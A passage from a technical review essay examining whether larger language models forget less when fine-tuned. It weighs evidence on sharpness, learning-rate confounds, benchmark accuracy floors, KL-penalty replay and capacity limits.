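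Chen and colleagues found a similar benefit with a different method. They added random noise to the parameters at every step while pretraining a 127-million-parameter model. When they then trained it on Alpaca, its loss on web text rose by 0.40 nats, compared with 0.55 for a model pretrained normally.

These interventions may change more than sharpness, so Watts and colleagues also measured the curvature directly. Sharpness-aware training and higher peak learning rates both lowered the curvature in the direction of the updates. They then used the curvature approximation to estimate how much the 60-million-parameter models forgot in each update on code. The estimates were close when the update's learning rate was low, but usually well above the actual forgetting at high rates or after very long pretraining. The approximation is therefore only a rough upper limit in the conditions where forgetting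 is worst.

### How the learning rate confounds size

In pretraining, the best learning rate falls as models get larger. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Predictable Scale*, trained 3,700 language models and fitted the best peak rate as

$$\eta = 1.79\,N^{-0.713}\,D^{0.307},$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of pretraining tokens. For the same text, a model with ten times the parameters should train at about a fifth of the rate. With ten times the text as well, it should train at about two-fifths. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026), a fit to models with 50 million to 400 million parameters gives a milder decline, by about half for each tenfold increase in size. Such formulas may also exaggerate the decline for very large models. *On the Nonlinearity of Learning Rate Scaling for LLM Training* (2026) reports that the best rate for large models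 and datasets is higher than an extrapolation from small ones would suggest.

A lower learning rate in pretraining should make larger models forget more, because it allows them to become sharper. Larger models also usually train with larger batches, which should have the same effect. *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that larger batches produced narrower basins, the regions around a trained model where the loss stays low, in models with 93 million and 170 million parameters. If larger models still forget less, they do so despite both settings.

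A lower learning rate in the update has the opposite effect, because the weights move less. If distance were proportional to the learning rate, a third of the rate would mean a ninth of the forgetting. Bethune and colleagues updated their two largest models at about a third of the rate of the others, so this could account for much of the size effect at the top of their range. The lower rate probably reduced forgetting by less than that. For arXiv text, a ninefold reduction would have made their law's predictions for the two largest models wrong by roughly 1% to 2.5%, more than the average error of 0.83% they found. Over 12,000 steps, the weights may have had time to cover much of the same distance even at the lower rate.

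Developers may have less reason to lower the learning rate for large models when updating them than when pretraining them. Thinking Machines' *Supervised Learning Hyperparameters* recommends a formula that adjusts the rate for a model's width. But O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) found in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* that the best rate hardly varied with size. They tested nine models with 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters on four customer datasets. With LoRA adapters, the best rate was about 0.001 throughout, and using that rate everywhere raised the loss by less than 0.01 nats compared with tuning it for each case. With full training, the best rate was about 0.00003 and declined at most slightly in larger models.

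As the learning rate increased, larger models became unstable first. At 0.003, Llama-3.1-8B failed to improve on its starting loss in 16 runs. A cautious developer might therefore choose a lower rate for a large model. These results concern how well the models learned the new data, and the rate that causes the least forgetting could vary with size differently. Still, they suggest that an experimenter can use the same rate to update models across a 50-fold range of sizes without making any of them learn much worse.

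However, models trained at the same learning rate don't necessarily move the same distance. At each step, Adam moves every parameter by roughly the learning rate, largely regardless of gradient size. All else equal, the squared distance is therefore about ten times as large for a model with ten times as many parameters. A larger model has to be flatter per parameter just to forget the same amount as a smaller one.

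### Are larger models flatter?

Chen and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that larger models have wider basins, meaning that their parameters can change more before performance collapses. They added random noise to the parameters of six Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, and tracked their scores on tests of general knowledge, mathematics, code and safety. The 7-billion-parameter model solved 88% of the coding problems without noise, 80% with noise of 0.003 per parameter, 45% at 0.005 and none at 0.006. The smallest model had no clear basin, and the largest model's basin was nearly twice as wide as that of the 7-billion-parameter model.

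Under the curvature approximation, adding noise of size $\sigma$ to every parameter raises the loss by $\tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2$ times the sum of the parameters' curvatures. If it takes twice as much noise to raise the 32-billion-parameter model's loss by the same amount, its sum must be about a quarter as large. Because the model also has 4.6 times as many parameters, its average curvature per parameter would be about an eighteenth as large, which would more than offset the longer distance that Adam moves a larger model.

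This calculation assumes that test scores track the loss, which is doubtful. A score changes only when noise flips an answer, so a model more confident in its right answers can lose more probability before its score drops. When Chen and colleagues used a probability-based measure, the 7-billion-parameter model's performance declined smoothly and the flat-bottomed basin disappeared. Pretraining is another confounder. If all the Qwen2.5 models were trained on the same amount of text, as the Qwen3 models reportedly were, the small ones had many more tokens per parameter, which may have made them sharper.

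Chen and colleagues also report that basins widen as pretraining continues, which they suggest could be a benefit of overtraining. Rofin and colleagues found the opposite. Timing may explain part of the disagreement, because Zhou and colleagues and Kalra and colleagues found that models become flatter early in pretraining, before any later sharpening. Model size may also matter. According to *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws* (2025), the loss along the direction of training first became sharper and then much flatter, and both changes were more pronounced in larger models.

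Random noise is also a poor substitute for an update, which moves the model in a particular direction. The 7-billion-parameter model's basin has a radius of about 251, and the longer of the two Alpaca updates moved the model only 3.14, about an eightieth of the way to the edge. An update as harmless as random noise would have done almost no damage at that distance. But when Chen and colleagues extended the change from an Alpaca update to the same length as the noise, safety scores collapsed sooner than under noise. In an earlier experiment that they cite, one pass through Alpaca raised the share of harmful responses from a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model from 0.3% to 16.1%. Chen and colleagues also searched for the most damaging direction in three models with 7 billion to 8 billion parameters, and a very short move in that direction destroyed every ability they tested. A larger model could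 therefore be flatter in most directions and still forget a lot.

The text used in an update affects the update's direction. Kalra and colleagues measured how large a step OLMo 2 could take on a mixture of mathematics and pretraining text before its loss on various kinds of text rose. When the mixture was mostly mathematics, the loss on pretraining text was about ten times as sharp in the direction of the step as the loss on the other tasks they measured. Adding pretraining text reduced this sharpness, which may be part of how replay works. After a billion tokens of training, about 60% pretraining text and a learning rate of 0.00003 gave the best compromise between mathematics and general knowledge. Kalra and colleagues tested only one model size, so their results can't show whether larger models have flatter directions available for the same update.

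### How far local approximations reach

The curvature approximation assumes that the update stays close to the starting point. In *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, Su and Zhang (2026) tested a simpler, linear approximation in models with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters. Each model learned a set of facts, or already knew them, and then trained on new ones through a LoRA adapter. They made small changes to the parameters and measured how the model's preference for the right answer to each old fact changed over the rest of the update. They then used these measurements to predict the effects of other small changes.

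The predictions were very accurate at every size, with correlations between 0.974 and 0.998. Larger models could therefore behave only slightly more linearly than smaller ones, at least for small changes. The method worked only with plain gradient descent. With Adam, which most developers use, the effects stopped growing in proportion to the nudges after about ten steps.

Even with plain gradient descent, five predictions of forgetting based on this linear approximation failed. In the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, forgetting a fact required a change about 18 times as large as the largest one on which Su and Zhang had checked the approximation. A change that much larger would multiply a linear effect by 18, but would multiply an effect of curvature by 324, because that effect grows with the square of the change.

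## The view that size gives no general protection

Several groups have found that larger models forgot at least as much as smaller ones. If they are right, the protection that other researchers report depends on the set-up, and developers can't rely on it. The quality of this evidence varies a lot, and the best-known result is the weakest.

### Larger models that fell further

In *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2023) tested four sizes of BLOOMZ, a family of multilingual models already tuned to follow instructions. They trained each model on five writing tasks in turn, such as simplifying text and writing headlines, and measured its general abilities after each task. To their surprise, larger models forgot more. The table shows scores on MMLU, an exam covering many subjects, and on a set of reading comprehension questions.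 The average drop is the mean over the five tasks, as a percentage of the starting score. The last column is a recalculation that allows for guessing.

| Parameters | MMLU, before and after | Average drop | Reading, before and after | Average drop | Share of above-chance reading score lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 billion | 27.2%, 23.8% | 9.5% | 36.8%, 27.3% | 18.0% | 81% |
| 1.7 billion | 28.7%, 24.5% | 10.7% | 42.7%, 30.1% | 24.3% | 71% |
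| 3 billion | 30.0%, 24.3% | 14.6% | 48.3%, 31.4% | 27.6% | 73% |
| 7.1 billion | 33.1%, 25.6% | 18.4% | 48.8%, 33.1% | 26.8% | 66% |

MMLU gives four options per question, so guessing scores about 25%. All four models ended within 1.2 points of that. The larger models mostly fell further because they started higher, as Luo, Yang and colleagues also suggest.

An invented example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose an update takes a small model from 30% to 25% on a four-option test and a large model from 45% to 25%. The large model has lost 20 points and the small one 5, or 44% of its starting score compared with 17%. But if a model either knows an answer or guesses, as Harmon and colleagues assume, the share of answers it knows is

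$$\text{known} = \frac{4 \times \text{accuracy} - 1}{3}.$$

Before the update, the small model had therefore learned 6.7% of the answers and the large one 26.7%. Afterwards, the test detected none of this knowledge in either model, so it can't show which model is more prone to forgetting. A milder update might have left the large model with most of its knowledge and the small one with none, or the reverse.

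Luo, Yang and colleagues' results allow a check on this explanation, because they also tested BLOOM, the model from which BLOOMZ was made, at 7.1 billion parameters. BLOOM started at 29.4% on MMLU, nearly 4 points below BLOOMZ, and its average drop was 13.5%, compared with 18.4% for BLOOMZ. The model with the higher starting score appeared to forget more, although the two were the same size. Instruction tuning (training on instructions paired with good responses) had an even bigger effect in another pair of models. LLaMA-7B and its instruction-tuned version, Alpaca-7B, started within about 2 points of each other, but the average drop was 34.6% for LLaMA and 18.1% for Alpaca. That gap is almost twice the gap between the smallest and largest BLOOMZ models.

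The reading questions are more informative because the models started further above chance. These questions also have four options, so I subtracted 25 points for guessing from every score. On this corrected scale, the smallest model lost 81% of its initial score and the largest lost 66%, so the largest did slightly better. The same correction gives no steady trend on the reasoning tests. The smallest models also trained with half the batch size, so they took twice as many steps at the same learning rate, which may have added to their forgetting.

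Harmon and colleagues corrected for guessing in a wider comparison that tested almost 30 combinations of model and training method on 12 benchmarks. Larger models forgot slightly less after further pretraining on code or mathematics and after instruction tuning. When instruction-tuned models received a large amount of extra training in reasoning, no single factor reliably explained how much they forgot. Correcting for guessing therefore removes most of the evidence that larger models forget more, and leaves them with only a small advantage.

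### The same trade-off at three sizes

An appendix to *RL's Razor* describes a much better test. The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 billion, 7 billion and 14 billion parameters to answer chemistry questions, using worked answers from GPT-4o as examples. They varied the learning rate, its schedule, the batch size and the number of passes through the data. They plotted accuracy on chemistry against performance on six older benchmarks, which covered common sense, general knowledge, following instructions and writing code. They drew each forgetting frontier by fitting a curve to the runs within 2 points of the best available trade-off.

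The trade-off had the same shape at all three sizes, and no model could reach high accuracy on chemistry without scoring substantially worse on the older benchmarks.

This result is hard to reconcile with a strong effect of size, because the researchers compared frontiers rather than single runs. If forgetting fell with size as steeply as in Bethune and colleagues' arXiv runs, the size-dependent part of forgetting would be about a third as large in the 14-billion-parameter model as in the 3-billion one. A 9-point loss in the small model would then correspond to a loss of about 3 points in the large one. Benchmark points don't convert neatly into nats, but a gap that big should have been visible.

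If all three models were pretrained on the same amount of text, the largest was also the least overtrained. That should have protected it further, but the trade-off still didn't improve.

The test covers only one task, one model family and less than a fivefold range of sizes, and the researchers compare the curves by eye instead of estimating how much they differ. It could easily have missed a 10% or 20% reduction in forgetting.

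*RL's Razor* also suggests why size might not matter much. It proposes that forgetting depends on how much an update changes the model's answers on the new task. It measures this change with the KL divergence, which is zero when the original and updated models give every answer the same probability and grows as those probabilities differ more.

The researchers tested this idea in a small image network that had learned to recognise both handwritten digits and items of clothing. They then trained it further to tell odd digits from even ones, accepting any label of the right kind, so a picture of a 4 could be labelled 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8. Some networks learned from an arbitrary choice among these labels. Networks that learned from labels chosen to stay as close as possible to their existing predictions kept the most knowledge of clothing, although they were no larger than the others and learned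 the new task just as well. Across all the training methods, the KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting. Measures of how much the parameters had changed accounted for only 34% to 58%, which also suggests that the size of the parameter change is a poor guide to forgetting when the training method varies.

In language models, the KL divergence accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting. If the relationship is the same at every size, two models that have to change their answers equally will forget equally. A larger model would then forget less only if its original answers were already closer to the training examples. The size test can't confirm this, because it compares models by their accuracy on chemistry, and two models with the same accuracy may have changed their answers by different amounts.

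### Different abilities, different patterns

*CapTrack* covers many more abilities but isolates the effect of size less well. It updated seven released models on legal or medical material mixed with general instructions, then measured changes on 28 benchmarks. It grouped the models as small (4 billion parameters), medium (8 to 14 billion) and large (70 and 80 billion), and found no consistent relation between size and forgetting across most abilities.

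Citation was the clearest exception. After instruction tuning on legal material, models became worse at pointing to the source that supported an answer, and smaller models declined more steeply. Small and medium models also had the worst losses in mathematics, showed the largest increase in refusals of vaguely worded requests, and were the main ones to lose accuracy in following a required output format. So there was no uniform trend, but these exceptions all favoured the large models.

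The comparison also mixes size with model family. The large group contains a Qwen model and a Llama model, while the small group contains a Qwen model and a Gemma model. On tests of knowledge and skills, legal instruction tuning lowered scores by 4.3% in Llama models and 11.3% in Gemma models, while the Qwen models stayed stable. If size had no effect and every model matched its family's average, the large group would still show a drop of about 2% and the small group nearly 6%, because of which families each group contains.

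The mix of families could also hide a benefit of size. Instruction tuning did the most damage to performance in languages other than English, mainly in Llama and Qwen models. Both large models belong to those families, while the small group includes a Gemma model that would have raised that group's average.

*CapTrack* used the same learning rate and a single pass through the data for every model, without matching how much they learned. After instruction tuning, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model improved by 9.6% on a set of legal tests, while the 70-billion-parameter one didn't improve at all. Among the Qwen models, the smallest gained 3.2% and the largest lost 0.7%. If a large model and a small one forget equally but only the small one learns, the large model has the worse trade-off on these tests, which a comparison of forgetting alone would miss. But the large models may have learned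 things about law that the tests didn't measure.

The training method had a clearer effect than size. Under matched conditions, instruction tuning lowered scores by an average of 12.7%, while preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two responses, lowered them by about 2.5%. *RL's Razor* found that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's own successful answers, left old abilities almost unchanged in the 3-billion-parameter model, while training on example answers damaged them substantially. A developer worried about forgetting might therefore reduce it more by changing the training method than by choosing a larger model.

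### Knowledge that is gone and behaviour that is suppressed

*CapTrack* counts some changes as forgetting even though they don't involve a loss of knowledge. For example, instruction tuning made the responses of Llama and Gemma models more than a third shorter, but a model that writes less may know just as much. Harmon and colleagues found a similar problem when they read the output of models trained on code. Such a model might answer a factual question correctly and then carry on writing code, and an automatic test could mark this as forgotten knowledge.

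*Two Timescales of Forgetting*, by Luo, Lee and colleagues, separated suppressed behaviour from erased knowledge in a model with 34 million parameters. The researchers pretrained the model on passages that switched at random between English and French sentences, then updated it on English alone. It almost stopped writing French within 100 steps. When they resumed training on both languages at that point, its French returned almost immediately, which showed that the French had been suppressed rather than erased. After 1,000 steps or more of English, the model had lost most of its French, and relearning it took nearly as long as it did for a model that had only ever seen English.

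Lowering the learning rate also slowed the two kinds of forgetting by different amounts. In models trained on an artificial grammar, cutting the rate to a third made suppression take about three times as many steps and the loss of internal representations about nine times as many.

Luo, Lee and colleagues explain the difference by how parameters move. Every batch of new data pushes the model away from the unwanted behaviour, so the changes add up, and after $t$ steps at learning rate $\eta$ a parameter has moved a distance proportional to $\eta t$. But representations decay through random differences between batches, which partly cancel out and move a parameter a distance proportional to $\eta\sqrt{t}$. To check this, they changed the loss so that it stopped pushing against patterns that were already unlikely. The representations decayed on the same schedule as before, so the decay was not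 caused by continued pressure against the old behaviour.

Size might affect the two kinds of forgetting differently. Suppression needs only a small, consistent change, which a large model can presumably make as easily as a small one. Erasure comes from random drift, and Chen and colleagues found that larger Qwen2.5 models could withstand more random noise in their parameters. A larger model might therefore keep its knowledge longer while changing its behaviour just as fast. If so, benchmarks could show no benefit from size even when a small model has permanently lost the knowledge and a large one has only stopped using it.

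No experiment described here tests this directly. Luo, Lee and colleagues updated two code models, with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, but they saw the separation only in some cases and didn't compare how much the two models forgot. Measuring the loss on old text wouldn't answer the question, because the loss on French rises as soon as the model assigns French a lower probability. Researchers would have to retrain updated models of several sizes on the old data and compare how quickly each one recovered.

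Randomness also matters for the narrower forgetting of individual training examples. In *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples*, Jagielski, Thakkar and colleagues (2022) count an example as forgotten when an attacker can no longer tell whether the model trained on it. Partway through training a ResNet-50 image classifier, they inserted a single batch of unusual images, each repeated ten times. At first the attacker could reliably detect the images' influence, but after ten more passes through the ordinary data, its precision had fallen to about 65%, compared with 50% for guessing.

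Models trained without randomness didn't forget in this sense. This suggests that a lack of capacity didn't cause the forgetting, since removing randomness doesn't add capacity. But the result partly reflects how Jagielski and colleagues define forgetting. If two runs differ only in the inserted images, their final parameters will usually differ too, and an attacker may be able to detect this even if neither model remembers anything useful about the images. The classifier could also lose its traces of particular images without getting worse at recognising others, so a model's memory for single examples is a poor guide to whether it will keep a language or a skill through an update.

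### Which negative results hold up

Researchers who find a size effect can raise two objections to this evidence. Most of it comes from finished models that differ in pretraining and later tuning as well as size. It also relies on benchmark scores, whereas Bethune and colleagues measured forgetting by the loss and found that it declined smoothly as model size increased.

Given these objections, the BLOOMZ result isn't evidence that larger models are more prone to forgetting. The accuracy floor is enough to explain the MMLU scores, and the reading scores, after adjusting for guessing, suggest that larger models forget slightly less.

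*CapTrack* supports the practical claim that choosing a larger model doesn't protect every ability. After an update on legal material, the 80-billion-parameter Qwen model gained 0.4% on a test of general knowledge but lost 16.4% on tests in several languages. Differences in pretraining might explain why that model was vulnerable, but a developer who relied on its size for protection would still have had the loss. The paper can't show that size has no effect, because its size groups contain different model families and its models learned different amounts.

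The size test in *RL's Razor* holds up best. Its models come from one family, and the most obvious difference in their pretraining should have made the larger ones more robust. An accuracy floor probably doesn't explain the result either, because the frontiers include many levels of damage, not only the endpoint of a severe update. The objection about benchmarks still partly applies, since a larger model could lose less probability on the right answers but get just as many questions wrong. However, the benefit of size can also be small when measured by loss, as it was in Ibrahim and colleagues' much larger updates.

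The sceptics are therefore right that larger models don't always forget much less, even when researchers compare the models' best available trade-offs. But the sceptics' evidence is too narrow to rule out a modest benefit, or a large one for other kinds of update. Repeating the chemistry experiment and measuring loss on old text as well as accuracy would show whether the benchmarks miss an effect of size.

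## Is lack of room the cause of the forgetting actually observed?

A model's limited capacity sets the least it can forget while learning something new, but an ordinary update may cause far more forgetting than that. If $\theta_0$ stands for the parameters before the update, the unavoidable part is

$$\text{unavoidable forgetting} = \min_{\theta\,:\,L_{\text{new}}(\theta)\,\le\,\text{target}} L_{\text{old}}(\theta) \;-\; L_{\text{old}}(\theta_0),$$

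which is the smallest rise in old loss among all parameter settings that do well enough on the new data. Any forgetting beyond that is avoidable, because the same model could have learned the same material at a lower cost. Lack of room can only explain the unavoidable part.

Replay can help show whether lack of room caused the forgetting, because it changes the training without adding parameters. Suppose an update raises the loss on old data by 0.5 nats, and the same update with replay reaches the same loss on new data but raises the loss on old data by only 0.1. At least 0.4 nats of the original forgetting was then avoidable. The other 0.1 might be unavoidable, or a better method might remove it too. Likewise, if replay didn't reduce the forgetting at all, a better method still might.

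### Keeping the old predictions fixed

Marek and colleagues ran the main experiments on this question. They trained on the sum of two losses,

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{new}} + \lambda\,L_{\text{replay}},$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the protection. Their main choice of replay loss is the KL divergence between the original model's predictions and the updated model's. At each position in the replay text, it is

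$$\sum_v p_0(v)\,\ln\frac{p_0(v)}{p(v)},$$

where $p_0(v)$ and $p(v)$ are the probabilities that the original and updated models give to token $v$. If the original model gives two possible tokens probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the updated model gives them 0.7 and 0.3, the penalty is 0.026 nats. If the updated model gives them 0.5 each, it is 0.19 nats.

The model can generate the replay text itself. Marek and colleagues freeze a copy of the model before the update and give it a single marker that identifies one of its pretraining datasets. The copy then writes a fixed length of text one token at a time, sampling each token from its own probabilities. This method needs no stored examples or prompts.

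In a small demonstration, a model with 2 million parameters learned four tasks in turn: adding three-digit numbers, reversing digits, sorting digits and adding modulo 1,000. With ordinary training, its accuracy on each earlier task collapsed as it learned the next. With self-generated replay, it kept all four. The model therefore had room for all four, so none of the forgetting under ordinary training was due to a lack of capacity.

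They found similar results in a 205-million-parameter model pretrained on 30 billion tokens of web text and updated on 10 million tokens of mathematics. The KL penalty led to the least forgetting, and self-generated text worked as well as real pretraining text. Ordinary next-token training on replay text was only slightly worse.

### A model that ran out of room

Marek and colleagues used a model with only 6 million parameters to find out when replay stops working. At 2 to 4 bits per parameter, it can store 12 to 24 million bits, or 3 megabytes at most. They pretrained copies of it on mixtures of English and Spanish in different proportions until the loss stopped falling. No mixture gave a low loss in both languages.

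This is their most direct evidence of a capacity limit, because it doesn't depend on an update. The models were trained on both languages throughout pretraining and still couldn't predict both well.

The researchers then updated two versions of the model on Spanish, using the KL penalty on self-generated text. One had been pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter, or about 120 million tokens, and the other on 17,000 per parameter, or about 100 billion. The version trained on less data improved at Spanish without getting worse at English. The other could improve at Spanish only by getting worse at English, and the strength of the penalty determined how much Spanish it gained and how much English it lost.

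The two versions are the same size, so this comparison tests the effect of saturation. It also makes the first version look better than it should, because that version began with a higher loss. A model trained on only 120 million tokens can still improve in many ways that help both languages, whereas the heavily trained one had already made those improvements and had more to forget.

A second set of runs varied both how long the 6-million-parameter model was pretrained and the strength of the KL penalty. Each update stopped when the model reached a fixed target loss on Spanish, or counted as a failure after 100 passes through the data. With a weak penalty, every model reached the target but forgot a lot of English. With a strong penalty, the models forgot less, but those pretrained longest never reached the target.

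### Models of different sizes with the same loss

The most direct evidence on size comes from Marek and colleagues. They took models of several sizes, all pretrained to the same loss, and updated them on Spanish in the same way. The larger models forgot less, and the small ones failed to reach the target under a strong penalty.

They also ran the kind of grid that Bethune and colleagues had thought would take too much compute, pretraining models of various sizes on various amounts of web text and then updating each to the same loss on mathematics. Among models with equal pretraining loss, the larger ones again forgot less. A KL penalty with $\lambda = 10$, this time on real pretraining text, removed most of the forgetting and had a much larger effect than model size did. With the penalty, larger models still forgot less.

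Most of the forgetting in the grid was therefore avoidable. Lack of room can explain at most the small part that remained under the penalty. Without replay, larger models must have had less of this avoidable forgetting too, and interference and sharpness are likelier explanations for that. Bethune and colleagues' results with 1% replay lead to a similar conclusion.

Matching the models by loss rules out one simple confounder, which is that larger models usually start an update with better predictions. But two models can have the same loss for different reasons. Suppose that 2 nats of a model's loss are irreducible, that another part shrinks as the model gets larger, and that a third part shrinks as it sees more text. Both of these models would then have a loss of 3.2 nats (the numbers are chosen only for illustration):

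| | Irreducible | Due to limited size | Due to limited text | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, long pretraining | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 3.2 |
| Large model, short pretraining | 2.0 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 3.2 |

If each reducible part of the loss falls as the 0.3 power of size or text, the large model has about 21 times as many parameters and the small one has seen about 100 times as much text. The small model would therefore have had roughly 2,000 times as many pretraining tokens per parameter. On the capacity view, this difference makes the comparison useful, because the small model is close to its own limit and the large one is far from it. But any other effect of long pretraining would also look like an effect of size.

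Two models with equal loss may also have learned different things, because the loss is an average over many tokens. One could be better at recalling rare facts and the other at grammar. In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) pretrained models with 2 million to 730 million parameters on artificial text for which they could calculate the lowest possible loss. Among models that had almost reached it, and so made nearly identical predictions, larger ones still did better on new tasks. A large network with its extra parameters set to zero could in principle match a small one exactly, so training must have led the larger models to a different and more useful solution.

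The mathematics grid may also exaggerate the advantage of larger models because it converts the rise in loss into a share of pretraining text lost. Suppose the loss of each model in the example above rises by 0.05 nats. That is equivalent to losing 52% of the pretraining text for the small model, but only 18% for the large one. The small model's share is so high because, by the end of its long pretraining, each extra token was lowering its loss very little. Two models that forgot equally in nats would therefore look very different in the grid. Marek and colleagues describe this conversion only for the mathematics runs, so the Spanish comparison is probably more reliable.

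### Could sharpness produce the same curves?

Marek and colleagues themselves showed that size and loss together don't determine how much a model forgets. They pretrained 6-million-parameter models on English at different learning rates, stopping each at a loss of 3.2 nats, then trained them on Spanish at different learning rates until they reached the same Spanish loss. A high rate in pretraining and a low rate in the update both reduced forgetting, with and without replay. Lowering the update's rate eventually stopped reducing forgetting and only made training longer, since a tenth of the rate needed ten times as many steps.

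These models had the same number of parameters and the same starting loss, so a simple count of spare bits would predict equal forgetting. The likeliest reason for the difference is sharpness, which a high pretraining rate keeps down. (Someone who holds the capacity view could reply that a model pretrained at a different rate might have stored a different number of bits, and the researchers didn't measure this.)

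Watts and colleagues made a more direct comparison, using 60-million-parameter models matched by pretraining loss. The models trained to be flatter forgot less when updated on each of five datasets. After an update on code, the flatter model forgot 80% less than an ordinary model pretrained on the same amount of text. If the flatter model shows what a network of that size can do, most of the ordinary model's forgetting came from how pretraining had arranged its parameters rather than from how many it had.

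Sharpness could therefore also explain part of the difference in forgetting between small and large models. When the two have equal loss, the small model has trained for much longer, which tends to make it sharper. Liu and colleagues found that among models with equal loss, the larger ones were flatter. Rofin and colleagues found that sharper checkpoints forget more at a fixed learning rate, so the small model could forget more even if it had plenty of room.

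Capacity and sharpness are also harder to separate than they sound once a KL penalty is in place. Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026), in *InstructReplay*, show that for small changes the penalty is approximately

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^{\top} H_R\,\Delta,$$

where $\Delta$ is the change in the parameters and $H_R$ measures how strongly each direction of change affects the model's predictions on the replay text. Directions that don't affect those predictions are free. A model with spare room, in this picture, is one that has many free directions left, and a full model is one in which almost any change disturbs something. What distinguishes the two explanations is that sharpness can vary between models of the same size and loss.

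The result of the mixture experiment is the hardest to explain by sharpness. A sharp model is easily damaged when an update moves it away from a good solution, but the models trained on English and Spanish from the beginning never had to make such a move, and they still couldn't do well in both languages. Some of the forgetting is very probably unavoidable for a 6-million-parameter model trained until its loss stops falling.

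### What a failed update can prove

Marek and colleagues also treat small models' failure to reach the target under strong replay as a sign of saturation. This is weaker evidence than it seems. With $\lambda = 10$, training settles at the point where lowering the new loss by another 0.01 nats would raise the KL penalty by 0.001. A model can therefore stop short of the target even if reaching it would have made the model forget very little English. The amount of English it loses under the strongest penalty that still lets it reach the target is more informative than the failure, so the researchers were right to test a range of strengths.

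Strong protection can also slow learning in a model with ample room. Shi and colleagues taught a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model 9,600 questions and answers about energy and engineering. The answers are about 30 tokens each, so the new material contains on the order of a million bits, a tiny fraction of what the model can store. Raising $\lambda$ from 0.25 to 4 still reduced what the model learned by a quarter, and it reduced forgetting only slightly. They stopped every run after 300 steps, so longer training might have closed the gap. The Spanish runs allowed more training, up to 100 passes, but a sharp model that can only take small steps might need even more.

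Linear regression gives some idea of how replay uses up room. With $p$ weights, $n$ new examples and $s$ replayed ones, a model can fit all the examples exactly as long as $n + s$ is less than $p$. A model with 1,000 weights can fit 100 new examples and 800 old ones, but with 950 old ones it generally can't fit them all exactly. He, Bai and Yang (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Rehearsal Scale in Continual Learning*, found a similar trade-off in image classifiers that learned 20 tasks in turn. As they increased the stored share of old data from nothing to 50%, the error on the newest task rose from 1.01 to 1.27. They didn't show that those networks were full, so the old data may instead have pulled the training in a different direction.

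A limited training budget produces another trade-off that looks like a lack of capacity. In *Replay on Demand*, Thede, Chen and colleagues (2026) updated models with 4 billion to 35 billion parameters on legal or German text. When they fixed the total number of training tokens, each replayed token replaced a new one, so more replay reduced both forgetting and learning. More training could relax this trade-off, whereas it couldn't relax one caused by a full model. The KL penalty in the Spanish runs avoided this problem by using separate batches of replay text.

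### Old facts that come back

Some forgetting reverses without replay, so the new information can't have overwritten what the model seemed to lose. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, pretrained a transformer on two sets of invented biographies, A and B, until it could recall all of them. They then updated it on new people whose details overlapped only with those in set B. Recall of set A collapsed before the model had learned the new facts. As it learned them, its recall of set A partly returned, although it never saw set A again. Recall of set A then declined slowly, and this second loss was lasting.

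Their explanation is that the model represents each person partly by features that everyone shares, so early training on the new facts pushes the representations of all the old people in the same direction. This shift favours the kinds of answers that are common in the new data and hides the answers of set A, but the differences between the old people survive. Once the model has to tell the new people apart, the shared shift interferes, and further training reverses it. The lasting decline comes from small changes specific to each fact, which keep building up.

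When Palit and colleagues subtracted the shared shift from the model's representations, the collapse disappeared. In a pretrained language model, removing a single direction from each weight update restored old facts at the same accuracy on the new ones. The model therefore had room for both. An experiment that ended at the bottom of the collapse would have shown severe forgetting that wasn't caused by lack of room. When the new people's details overlapped with both sets, the collapse didn't occur and recall of both declined steadily, so a capacity limit would be more likely to appear in the steady decline than in the collapse.

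Changing the optimizer can also reduce forgetting without replay. Han and colleagues changed it for seven models and cut forgetting by 39% to 68%, in most cases without making the models learn less.

### Tests in larger models

Marek and colleagues used models with at most 46 million parameters in most of their experiments, because they needed to pretrain many models far beyond the usual amount. They also inferred capacity from model size and pretraining loss instead of measuring how much each model had stored. No published experiment appears to have repeated their matched-loss comparison with models of a billion parameters or more, but several have tested whether forgetting is avoidable at that scale.

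In their own largest test, they updated a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, already tuned as a chatbot, on about 200,000 examples of a language for designing computer chips. To generate replay text, they gave the model only the marker that opens a document, and it produced text such as medical abstracts and Python code. The KL penalty almost eliminated forgetting, whether the replay text came from the model itself or from another model's pretraining data. But when they trained the model to predict that pretraining data in the ordinary way, it forgot more than without replay, probably because it had a second new kind of text to learn.

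Shi and colleagues tested self-generated replay in three models with 3 billion to 4 billion parameters, each updated on two sets of new facts. Ordinary training lowered the average score on five general benchmarks by 28.1 points. Replay of text that the models had written from a bare opening marker, as in the Llama test, reduced this to 9.2 points, and replay of their own answers to general instructions reduced it to 2.4. The models learned about as many new facts in all three cases. (The researchers borrowed the sampling method but not the rest of the earlier recipe.)

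More than nine-tenths of that forgetting was therefore avoidable. Much of it wasn't a loss of knowledge. After training on short factual answers, the models' typical response to an instruction shrank from 190 words to 20, while their scores on a multiple-choice knowledge test, which didn't require them to write anything, fell by only 0.4 points. One of the three models was the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3, so heavy pretraining hadn't left it unable to absorb a small update, though this doesn't show how large an update it could absorb.

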